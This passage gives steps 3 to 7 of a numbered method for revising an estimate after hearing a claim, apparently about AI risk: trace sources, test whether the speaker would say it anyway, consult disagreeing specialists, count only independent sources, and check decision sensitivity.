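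3. Trace the claim to its source. If the current estimate already includes that source, leave the estimate alone.
4. Ask how likely the speaker would have been to say the same thing if it were false. If the answer is "just as likely", leave the estimate alone.
5. If the speaker offers a new fact or argument, put it to at least two specialists who disagree with each other, including one from outside the AI industry. Let them question each other.
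6. Change the estimate once for each independent source, however many people repeat it. Use the same rule for reassurances.
7. Check whether the decision would be different at the low and high ends of the range. If it wouldn't, act. If it would, decide what evidence would settle the matter, who will collect it and when to look again.
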